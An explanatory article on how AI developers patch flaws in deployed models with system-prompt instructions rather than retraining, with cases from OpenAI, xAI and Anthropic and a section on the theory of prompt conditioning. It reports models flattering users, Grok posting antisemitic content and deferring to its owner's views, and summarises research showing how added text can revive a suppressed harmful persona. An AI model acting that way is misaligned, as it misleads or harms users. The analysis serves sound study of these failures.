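# Working around known AI model flaws with instructions instead of retraining

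## What does it mean to fix a model with instructions?

A large language model is a program that produces text or computer code in response to written input. Models often come out of training with habits that their developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, did not want, such as flattering users or opening every answer with the same word. The developer can retrain the model to remove the habit, or it can leave the model unchanged and add text, either an instruction that the model receives with every request or advice to the people who use it. OpenAI added such an instruction to its coding tool Codex to stop the model GPT-5.5 from bringing up goblins, as the company explained in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

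### How behaviour gets into a model

A language model learns its behaviour from examples rather than having it written line by line. The model is a network of simple connected units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers against examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then turns the base model into something like an assistant.

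OpenAI described its post-training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a ChatGPT update that had made the model flatter people. The company starts with supervised fine-tuning, training the base model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure different things, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it, and the developer has to decide how much each should count.

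Unwanted habits can enter during training, because a reward signal may favour something that nobody meant to reward. For instance, users sometimes give a thumbs-up to answers because they are agreeable, and a model trained on that feedback may become more agreeable in general, even when the user is wrong. The habit is then a tendency in the model's weights, so an engineer can't remove it by deleting a line of code.

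Retraining means any change to a model's weights meant to alter its behaviour, from a short fine-tuning run to training a whole new model. Developers can keep fine-tuning an existing model without repeating the pretraining. OpenAI, for example, released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training. It is simpler to roll back to an earlier version of the model or prompt, but that helps only if the earlier version did not have the fault.

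### How a system prompt acts on a finished model

After training, a model's weights stay fixed, so anything else that shapes an answer has to come from the input. A system prompt, which OpenAI also calls a developer prompt, is text that a developer places before every conversation and that the user usually does not see. The model processes this text along with the user's message, and both influence the answer. If the developer deletes a line from the prompt, that line has no effect on the next conversation, because the weights never changed.

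Most of the text in system prompts has nothing to do with faults. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) used a simple automatic classifier to sort the contents of 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed, from 62 companies. About 58% of the words dealt with tools and procedures, such as how to search the web or edit a file, and about 5% with safety policy. These shares are rough, because the classifier got only 35 of 48 test passages right. The writer Drew Breunig found a similar pattern in *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt*, where nearly 80% of the 16,739 words in a 2025 prompt for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, concerned tools. Lines that looked like repairs appeared throughout that prompt, both among the tool instructions and in the part on Claude's general behaviour.

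A model gives the system prompt priority over the user's messages because its developer trained it to. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it gives every instruction an authority level, and that the model should favour the higher level when two instructions conflict. Neither businesses nor users can override the small set of hard rules at the top. But the model learns to follow this ranking in training, like any other behaviour. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), a model can still give the user's request too much weight and follow it over the system prompt. An instruction against a fault therefore depends on the same weights that hold the fault, because they also determine whether the model follows the instruction.

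A jailbreak is input written to make a model break its rules. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as a conflict between instructions of different rank, in which a user tries to override a system instruction to be safe. How much jailbreaks matter depends on the flaw the instruction is meant to fix. Hardly anyone has a motive to get around an instruction about a verbal tic, but people who want dangerous help will try to get around an instruction that prevents the model from giving it.

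### Where developers can treat a known flaw

A developer that knows of a flaw can intervene in several places. These interventions differ in speed, and at least as much in how many people they reach.

| Place | Who acts | How long it takes | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and rewards | The model's developer | Weeks or months if the change has to wait for a newly pretrained model, less if it goes into the next round of post-training | Users of later models; nobody who stays on the current one |
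| Weights of the current model | The model's developer | A new round of post-training and testing; for a rollback, about 24 hours in OpenAI's 2025 case | Users of every product that switches to the new or restored weights |
| System prompt | Whoever runs the product | Hours: OpenAI changed ChatGPT's prompt on the night of the day it judged the update a failure | Users of that product |
| Filters that block harmful input or output | Whoever runs the product | Short for adjusting an existing filter, longer for building and testing a new one | Users of that product, for content that the filter can recognise |
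| Advice to developers who build on the model | The model's developer writes it, and each business has to act on it | Quick to publish; the effect waits on each business | Users of the businesses that follow it |
| Warnings to users | The developer or the business writes them, and each user has to act on them | Quick to publish; the effect waits on each user | Users who notice the warning and heed it |

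A system prompt covers fewer uses of a model than its weights do because of the way companies sell their models. A business can reach a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets the business's own software send text to the model and get an answer back. For example, a shop might build a customer service chatbot on Claude this way, using its own system prompt instead of the one in Anthropic's apps. On its page *System prompts*, Anthropic explains that it periodically updates the prompt for its website and apps, and that these updates "do not apply to the Claude API".

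So if Anthropic suppresses a habit with a line in its app's prompt, the shop's customers will still see the habit unless the shop copies the line. The shop may not be able to, because for current models Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Even a shop that has the right line would be wise to test it, because the line was written for use with different instructions.

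The shop's customers know less than the shop does. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, describe a "prompt stack": the model's developer sets base rules, the business adds its own, and users may add preferences, but these parties can't fully see each other's text. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that users, at the bottom of the stack, can neither inspect nor change the layers above them. A customer who meets a fault in the shop's chatbot has no way to know that the same model behaves better in Anthropic's own app, or that the difference comes from one sentence missing from the shop's instructions.

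### Style, patches and usage guidance

Many system prompt instructions set a product's style rather than correct a flaw in the model. Until March 2026, OpenAI offered ChatGPT users a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt instructed the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor with a love of science. OpenAI chose that style for one product, and another product using the same model could reasonably have a different one.

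A prompt patch is an instruction added to a system prompt to suppress a known unwanted behaviour. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, described one in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). Claude had learned in training to start nearly everything with "certainly". Askell wrote an instruction against it that also listed several other affirmations, because the model would otherwise have swapped one for another. Anthropic removed the instruction after later training reduced the habit. Askell called patching the "less robust but faster way of just solving problems". She would write "never" in the hope that the model would slip only a couple of percent of the time instead of 20 or 30%, though she gave these figures as illustrations, not measurements.

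Her account suggests a way to tell a patch from a choice of style. If the developer could change the weights at no cost, it would no longer need the patch. But it might well keep the style instruction, since it would not want every product built on the model to sound like a nerdy mentor.

Outsiders have to apply this test by guesswork. Breunig noticed lines in the prompt for Claude 3.7 that read like hotfixes, which are quick repairs programmers make before a more lasting one. One told the model to number the letters in a word before saying how many there were. Those lines were gone from the prompt for Claude 4, and when Breunig tried a letter-counting question, the new model got it right without help. A new line told Claude not to begin by praising the user's question. Breunig concluded that training had made the old lines unnecessary, and that the new one was a response to ChatGPT's flattery,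 which had been discovered too late for Anthropic to train against it. His conclusion about the old lines is better supported because he could test the model, while his explanation of the new line rests mostly on timing.

Some lines fit neither description. The same prompt gave Claude 3.7 the name of the US president, because the inauguration came after the model's training data ended. That line supplies a missing fact without changing the model's habits.

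Usage guidance is advice or warnings meant to help people compensate for a model's known flaw. A developer might advise businesses to have a person review the model's legal citations, or put a notice in the chat window that answers can be wrong. After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised to explain known limitations when it announced incremental updates. Such an explanation becomes usage guidance if it includes advice on what to do about the limitations. Unlike a prompt patch, which relies on the model to follow an instruction, usage guidance relies on people, who may be busy or may never have read it.

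When developers use prompt patches or usage guidance, they know the model has a fault and leave it in the weights. Style instructions are different because there is no fault to repair.

### What would count as an answer

Whether it is acceptable to fix a model with instructions depends on whether the instructions work, whether anyone outside the company can check them, and whether the company is being honest with the people who rely on the model.

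To show that a patch works, someone has to run the same model with and without the instruction and count how often the fault appears. One good answer proves little, since a model can succeed on a prompt once and fail on the next try. The test requests have to resemble real use, including long conversations and, for some faults, hostile users. The test should also look for new problems, such as a model that stops flattering people but becomes curt. For usage guidance, the test should measure whether people who have seen the warning make fewer mistakes than people who have not. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions and found conflicting claims about whether they work. In some studies an explicit statement of values reduced unsafe output, and in others models remained unsafe for certain uses despite explicit safety directives. A claim that instructions do or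 don't work should therefore specify the fault, the model and the conditions.

Neumann and colleagues distinguish the assumption that a prompt shows what the developer intends from the assumption that writing a constraint into it makes the model comply. People tend to blur the two because prompts are easy to read, but a prompt can state the developer's intention accurately while the model does not follow it. An outside check therefore requires the actual text, knowledge of which users receive which version, and enough access to run the model with and without the instruction. The United States and the European Union have both begun to treat system prompts as something policy can address, and Neumann and colleagues warn of a "false sense of control" if the text turns out to be a poor guide to behaviour.

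A temporary fix is not deceptive in itself, and it may spare users weeks of a fault that retraining would take longer to remove. Whether the developer is being honest depends on what it tells people. A business can run into trouble if it believes the fault is gone when an instruction is only suppressing it, and then builds on the API without that instruction. Judging a particular case requires comparing what the developer knew with what it told businesses and users: that the fault is still in the model, how often it appears despite the instruction, which products don't include the instruction, and whether a permanent fix is coming.

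## Why do developers patch deployed models with instructions, and what has followed?

Between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI each changed a system prompt to deal with a fault in a deployed model. Most public information about these cases comes from the companies, which have explained what they did in more detail than how well it worked.

### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

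OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Friday 25 April 2025. A week later, OpenAI wrote that the updated model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided that the update had failed. It changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

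OpenAI did not publish the two prompts, but a well-known jailbreaker had extracted both, and the programmer Simon Willison compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). OpenAI told the model in the old prompt to match the user's "vibe" and tone, and in the new one to be warm but honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, announced the change, saying the company had launched the update with a system message that had unintended effects and had now "found an antidote". His account implied that a bad instruction had caused the flattery and that replacing it had fixed the problem. Willison at first blamed the line about the user's vibe, but corrected his post after OpenAI confirmed that the line was not the cause. Other observers reported that it had been in the prompt since long before the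 flattery began. The new prompt was a temporary workaround while OpenAI restored the old model.

OpenAI later attributed the problem to training. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery, though it called this an early assessment. None of the tests before the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because the automated test results looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it, even though some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

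The effect of the Sunday-night instruction is hard to judge. OpenAI wrote that it made the change to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", but it gave no count of flattering answers before and after, and the rollback began within a day. In August, OpenAI was less enthusiastic about the method. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the report on tests and safeguards published with its next major model, describes system prompts as easy to modify but as having "a more limited impact on model outputs" than changes in post-training. It also mentions that OpenAI adjusted the prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in production, which suggests that the restored model was somewhat sycophantic too. OpenAI trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy, and in early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest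 GPT-4o.

### Grok's antisemitic posts and its searches for Musk's opinions, July 2025

xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. Musk thought its answers too progressive and accused it in June 2025 of "parroting legacy media". Over the 4 July weekend, xAI instructed Grok to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic comments, recommended Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended its replies that evening.

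xAI did not blame the weekend's instructions. According to its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to other code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought a set of old instructions back into use. To find out which of them mattered, xAI ran ablations, meaning that it took out parts of the prompt and checked whether the behaviour changed. It ended up with three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another asked it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and another asked it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In the part of the statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, xAI explained that these lines led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. The instructions were live for 16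 hours before xAI disabled the bot and removed them.

This explanation calls for some caution. Willison noticed that the line about not being afraid to offend does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, so nobody outside the company could confirm when xAI had used it. Musk also gave several explanations. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports that he said Grok had been too compliant with users, and then blamed "a system prompt regression". On 12 July, in a post embedded in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to use the system prompt to avoid both "woke" answers and MechaHitler, and had found it surprisingly hard. He wrote that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", and that he expected a coming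 foundation model to do much better.

Musk's remark is compatible with xAI's statement. The old lines may well have triggered the posts, but only because the model was already able to write such things, and deleting the lines did not remove that ability.

The New York Times measured how far xAI's prompt changes had moved Grok's answers. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the May prompt. Under the July prompt, in which xAI asked for politically incorrect answers, it replied that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

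By 11 July the changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The test used only 41 questions, so some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. Even so, xAI could clearly shift Grok's politics with a few sentences, but not in the direction Musk wanted on every topic. A version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which lacks the public bot's instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

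Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, had two faults that did not come from its instructions. If a user asked for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web, found the MechaHitler meme and answered with that. If a user asked for its opinion on a contested subject, it often looked up what Musk thought. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that when asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The system prompt contained no instruction to do this, and included an instruction to find sources representing all parties. Willison's explanation was that the model had information about who built it and who owned the company, and inferred that it should give Musk's views. When users instead asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a longer answer that drew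 on a range of sources.

xAI dealt with both faults in the prompt. By 13 July the prompt contained a statement that taking opinions from Musk's public remarks was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", along with a note that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later xAI added a firmer line, under which answers had to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. For questions about Grok's identity, xAI instructed the model to distrust outside sources and avoid searching. Willison (2025) noted that the company later extended this instruction with the words "even when asked", presumably because a user who asked for a search could still get one. So xAI said openly, in the prompt itself, that it was using an instruction until it could repair the model. It did not say there when the repair would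 come.

### GPT-5.5's goblins, April 2026

OpenAI investigated a much less harmful habit of its models in much more detail. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began counting its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the count. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

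The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI checked where the goblins were appearing. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. But goblin mentions had also been rising from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was contributing.

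Engineers then compared answers from the model's reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets the engineers checked, so OpenAI had unknowingly been rewarding the model for mentioning them.

This did not explain why goblins also appeared for users who had never chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI attributes this to its reuse of some of the model's own answers as examples in later fine-tuning, which meant that a tic rewarded in one round became training data for the next. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions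 of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 used the words less often once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used them more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added its instruction to the Codex prompt.

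The instruction forbids GPT-5.5 to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". After OpenAI posted the prompt online, Gizmodo pointed out in *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* that the instruction appears twice. Gizmodo also reported that Barron Roth, a Google employee, had been running GPT-5.5 agents in a different program. One of them used "goblin" in its messages several times in one day, roughly where a person would write "thingy". An OpenAI employee who works on Codex replied that this was one of the reasons for the instruction.

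OpenAI did not report how often GPT-5.5 mentions goblins in Codex with and without the instruction. The LessWrong post *Goblin mode 24 hours later* describes a small outside test that ran each question ten times on each of five GPT models, both with no system prompt and with the whole Codex prompt. GPT-5.5 rarely mentioned goblins in either condition, so the test could not show whether the instruction worked on that model. But when GPT-5.2 was asked for its favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", it answered "goblin" eight times out of ten without the prompt and never with it.

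The post, described in its own text as a surface-level study, presented these results as evidence against an origin in reward training, and slightly favoured the idea that a coding persona sometimes brings the habit out. OpenAI's evidence about the origin is far better, since it comes from real traffic and from the training runs themselves. The two can be reconciled, because a habit learned in training may still appear mainly in certain kinds of work, and short questions about fantasy may not bring it out.

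In April 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had cleaned the training data and removed the reward, and said only that goblins should now be less likely to appear too often. It gave no count from a model trained entirely after these changes, so its account doesn't show whether they got rid of the habit.

### Claude Code's length limit, April 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the model wrote a great deal, which made it better at hard problems. Anthropic nevertheless tried to shorten the output through training, changes to how the product displays the model's reasoning, and the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool. A new instruction in that prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls, such as running a command or opening a file, and to 100 words in its final reply unless the task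 needed more.

Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks, and scores did not drop on any of the evaluations it ran. It then shipped the instruction with Opus 4.7. Users were already complaining that Claude Code had gotten worse, and Anthropic was investigating. The investigation was difficult because three separate changes had affected different users at different times.

| Change to Claude Code | In force | Models affected |
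|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| A bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

The length limit can't have caused the complaints made in March, because Anthropic didn't ship it until 16 April. Anthropic found its effect by line-by-line ablation, which means running a set of coding tests with the full prompt, then rerunning them with a different line removed each time. If the score rises when a line is missing, that line was lowering it. This time Anthropic used a broader set of tests than before the release, and one of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A 3% drop in one model could be chance,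 but that is less likely when two models show it. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic doesn't explain exactly how the limit caused harm. A plausible reason is that a model does some of its thinking in the text it writes between steps, so a limit meant to change its style would also have restricted its thinking and made it less capable.

The company promised tighter controls on prompt changes. Whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, it now runs a broad set of evaluations separately for each model, and it continues the ablations. It also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. To keep changes meant for one model from reaching others, it added guidance to its CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude reads when working on the company's code. Changes that might make the model less capable get a longer trial period and a gradual release. In July, Thariq Shihipar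 of the Claude Code team added that a designated owner has to approve every change to the system prompt (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*).

These controls would probably have caught the length limit, but ablation can miss other problems. Anthropic wrote that the limit did its damage in combination with other prompt changes, and removing one line at a time can miss two lines that are harmful only together, or two that each make up for the other's absence. Ablation also requires a test that detects the problem. When Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that a prompt change improved the output, Cat Wu, also of the Claude Code team, said it could not. The team started with tests of whether Claude completes coding tasks correctly, and has been adding tests for annoying habits, such as telling the user it is time to go to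 sleep.

### Why the instruction comes first

The obvious advantage of instructions is speed. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's prompt before it began the rollback, about as quickly as a company can respond to a fault in such a large product. A rollback would have done little about the goblin habit, because GPT-5.4 had it too, and would have meant giving up whatever else GPT-5.5 did better.

A developer can also write an instruction before it understands the fault, because the instruction only has to describe the symptom. To train away its models' mentions of goblins, OpenAI had to know what was rewarding them, and about four months passed between when it first counted them in November and when it changed its training after GPT-5.4. But the description in an instruction has to be complete. OpenAI listed six creatures and then added all others, much as Askell had done with Claude's "certainly". A working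 patch can also mislead people about the cause. McLaughlin's announcement made the flattery look like a problem with the prompt, when the main problem was in the weights.

Training schedules are another reason developers use instructions. When OpenAI found the faulty reward, GPT-5.5 was already training on data full of references to goblins. OpenAI could have filtered the data and started again, or added another round of fine-tuning, but either would have been a lot of work to fix a word that many users found charming. The case for relying on an instruction is weaker when the flaw is more serious. When Grok praised Hitler, xAI took it offline, and people would not have accepted a sentence in the prompt as a sufficient response while the posts continued.

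Prompt changes are cheaper to make than to maintain. The Decoder describes xAI's use of them as fast and cheap but risky, and part of the risk is that a single person can make one, as happened at xAI in February and May 2025. Once a change is made, the model has to process the system prompt with every request, and proper testing has to cover each model that receives it. According to OpenAI's advice to developers using GPT-5.6, quoted by Willison, leaner system prompts cut the cost of a sample of coding tests by between 33% and 67%. Those savings came from removing repeated instructions and examples and from simplifying tool descriptions, so removing a single line about goblins would save very little, though prompts get long as developers add such lines.

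An instruction is also easy to undo. Anthropic removed the length limit as soon as it saw the test result, without changing the model. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex with the goblin lines deleted, for users who want to keep the creatures. But a company has to notice the damage before it can decide to reverse a change, and Anthropic had tested the length limit for weeks without noticing any.

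### What added instructions break

The length limit made Claude Code slightly worse at its main job. Other side effects are harder to see because they affect only some requests. Shihipar's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an example from an older Claude Code prompt. Earlier models often wrote incorrect comments, the notes that programmers leave in code to explain it. Anthropic therefore instructed them to write none by default, and never more than one short line. The company knew that some users wanted comments and that some complicated code needed them, but it kept the rule because the models did worse without it.

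Wu described the same problem. When the team reviewed the prompt, they found instructions that were right only about 90% of the time, but the model received them every time. One told Claude to always check its work after changing the part of a program that users see, which is sensible for a new page layout but a waste of time for a quick one-word correction.

Instructions can also conflict with each other. When Anthropic's staff read records of their own sessions with Claude Code, they found single requests that contained both an instruction to add documentation "as appropriate" and a ban on comments. The conflicting lines came from the system prompt, the user and skills, which are instruction files the model loads for particular tasks. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but only after spending effort on the contradiction. Shihipar said prohibitions cause particular trouble because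 newer models respond to them very strongly, so a "do not" in the system prompt can confuse the model when the user later asks for the forbidden thing. Anthropic now tries to give the models fewer prohibitions and more background.

Instructions can change a model's answers to questions that developers had no reason to test. In the LessWrong test, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" ten times out of ten when asked whether goblins are good or bad, and "good" ten times out of ten when given the Codex prompt. GPT-5.4 went from eight "bad" answers to none. The test added the entire prompt, so some other part of it may be responsible, such as the instructions on personality. A coding tool's answer about goblins matters little, but a prompt could also reverse its answer to a question that does matter.

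By July 2026 Anthropic had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and reported no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It replaced the rule about comments with an instruction to write code that matches the surrounding code, including its comments. OpenAI also recommends leaner prompts for GPT-5.6, which scored roughly 10 to 15% higher with them in its sample.

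The figure of 80% overstates how much Anthropic gave up, because some of the text moved elsewhere. The instructions for reviewing and checking code went into skills, and those for using tools went into the tools' descriptions. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the deleted text patched old faults and how much was examples and repetition. It found "no measurable loss" from the deletion, but its tests had also shown none from the length limit before the broader evaluation found one.

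The shortened prompt is also used only for the most advanced models. Older ones still receive the full prompt, Wu said, because they lack the judgement to do without it. Anthropic therefore maintains a different prompt for each model. A business that builds a coding tool on several models, including cheap ones, has to work out which of the old instructions each model still needs.

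## What does an added instruction change inside the model?

An instruction in a system prompt changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes layer by layer as it processes text, but not its weights. The model uses the last layer's activations to calculate how likely each possible next word is, so the instruction changes those probabilities too. Statisticians call this conditioning. The learned tendency remains in the weights and can return whenever other text affects the output more than the instruction does.

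### A worked example

Suppose a model has a sound mode and a flawed mode, and 10% of its conversations are in the flawed mode when it has no instruction, so the odds of that mode are 1 to 9. The developer then adds an instruction against the flaw. Suppose that in the model's training text, this instruction is 20 times more likely to appear before sound behaviour than before flawed behaviour. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds of the flawed mode fall by a factor of 20, to 1 to 180.

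Later the user writes something that favours the flawed mode by 10 to 1. If the flaw is flattery, this might be a long message praising their own business plan.

| What the model has received | Odds of flawed to sound | Share of conversations in the flawed mode |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The instruction | 1 to 180 | 0.55% |
| The instruction, then text favouring the flaw by 10 to 1 | 1 to 18 | 5.3% |

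These numbers are illustrative and were not measured on a real model. The instruction removes about 94% of the flawed conversations, but a product with 10 million conversations a day would still have about 55,000 flawed ones daily.

The arithmetic treats the instruction as a piece of evidence with no higher rank than the user's message. Developers train models to favour the system prompt, which in this picture makes the instruction's factor larger than 20, but still finite. The flaw can also return abruptly. A second message as strong as the first would raise the flawed share from 5.3% to 36%, and a third would raise it to 85%.

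Real models sometimes follow this pattern closely. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, whether it would say various statements. They placed up to 128 sample answers before each question, written in the style of, for example, a narcissist or a psychopath. They then fitted a formula in which the samples add evidence to the model's starting odds. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data not used for the fitting. With more samples, the model's answers changed slowly at first, then quickly once the odds were near even.

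Bigelow and colleagues also found that each extra sample answer counted for less than the one before, unlike in the toy example. If the same holds for instructions, the second copy of the goblin rule in OpenAI's Codex prompt added less than the first. But they tested sample answers, not instructions, and their formula describes averages over many answers from small models.

### Behaviours that are rare but not gone

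Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the same idea into a set of proofs. They treat a model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part, with weight α, and a well-behaved part, with weight 1 − α. After the model receives a text *s*, the odds of the ill-behaved part are:

α / (1 − α) × (probability of *s* under the ill-behaved part) / (probability of *s* under the well-behaved part)

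In the toy example, α is 0.1 and the instruction makes the last ratio 1/20.

The proofs rest mainly on two assumptions. One is that the ill-behaved part stays bad on average whatever text comes before. The other is that the two parts remain distinguishable, so that each further sentence typical of the ill-behaved part keeps raising its odds, by a factor of at least e^β on a suitable average. If both hold, some text exists that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its ill-behaved part. The number of sentences this takes is at most:

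(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here ε is how closely the model's behaviour must match that of the ill-behaved part. Because α appears only inside a logarithm, making the behaviour much rarer gives little extra protection. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was between 5 and 20 for the models they tried. Even when β is 5, making a behaviour a thousand times rarer adds less than a sentence and a half to the text needed to bring it back.

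This result applies to any method that makes a behaviour rare without removing it, including training. It therefore favours retraining over instructions only if the retraining removes the ill-behaved part. A further theorem shows that a fixed prompt placed by a developer before the conversation helps, but only by a finite amount. The text needed to overcome the prompt grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own good replies also count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so a user needs even more text.

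To test this, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable and fed its sentences to the normal chat model. The chat model turned disagreeable after about three sentences. Adding its default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

How far this applies to a real patch depends on its assumptions. Wolf and colleagues point out that any model can be written as a mixture of better and worse parts. That doesn't guarantee that the worse part keeps behaving badly as the text continues. Continued bad behavior is plausible for a persona, such as a hostile character that the model keeps playing, but much less plausible for a verbal tic, since a model can mention a goblin once and go back to fixing the code.

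The theorem on fixed prompts also treats the prompt as a sample of well-behaved text. But a prompt patch is a command, and developers train models to obey commands, so one short line may affect the model far more than its length suggests. The experiment has a similar weakness, because it used the disagreeable copy as a stand-in for the model's real ill-behaved part, which nobody can extract.

Finally, the proofs show that harmful prompts exist, but not that ordinary users will write them. The proofs matter most when someone is looking for such prompts, and experiments are needed to measure how often attackers succeed. Wolf and colleagues also note that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model.

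### What retraining can do that a prompt cannot

Conditioning can only favour behaviour that the model is already capable of. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) traced this limit to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other words in the input as it processes each one. Attention gives every word a share, and the shares add up to one. Text placed in front of the input takes some of the total, but within that layer it leaves the proportions among the remaining words unchanged, whereas retraining can change them. If a layer draws mostly on "salad" when it processes "tomato", no added text can make that layer draw more on another word of the same sentence than on "salad". The layer's output becomes a blend of what it was before and a fixed contribution from the added text.

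Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on very small models. They used prefixes made of freely adjustable numbers, which can do everything a prompt made of words can do and more.

| What the small model had learned | New task | With the best prefix found | With changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting digits in ascending order | Sorting in descending order | 0% correct | 85% correct |
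| Four tasks at random, including sorting both ways and adding one | One of the four on demand | 90% or more | High (no figure given) |
| The same four tasks | Sorting in ascending order, then adding one | 93% | Not reported |
| The same four tasks | Counting how often each digit occurs | 0 to 1% | 92% |

The prefix could select a skill the model already had or combine two of them, but it could not add a missing one. On counting, a prefix scored 0%, while a change to the weights that used no more adjustable numbers reached 92%, so a shortage of adjustable numbers does not explain the prefix's failure.

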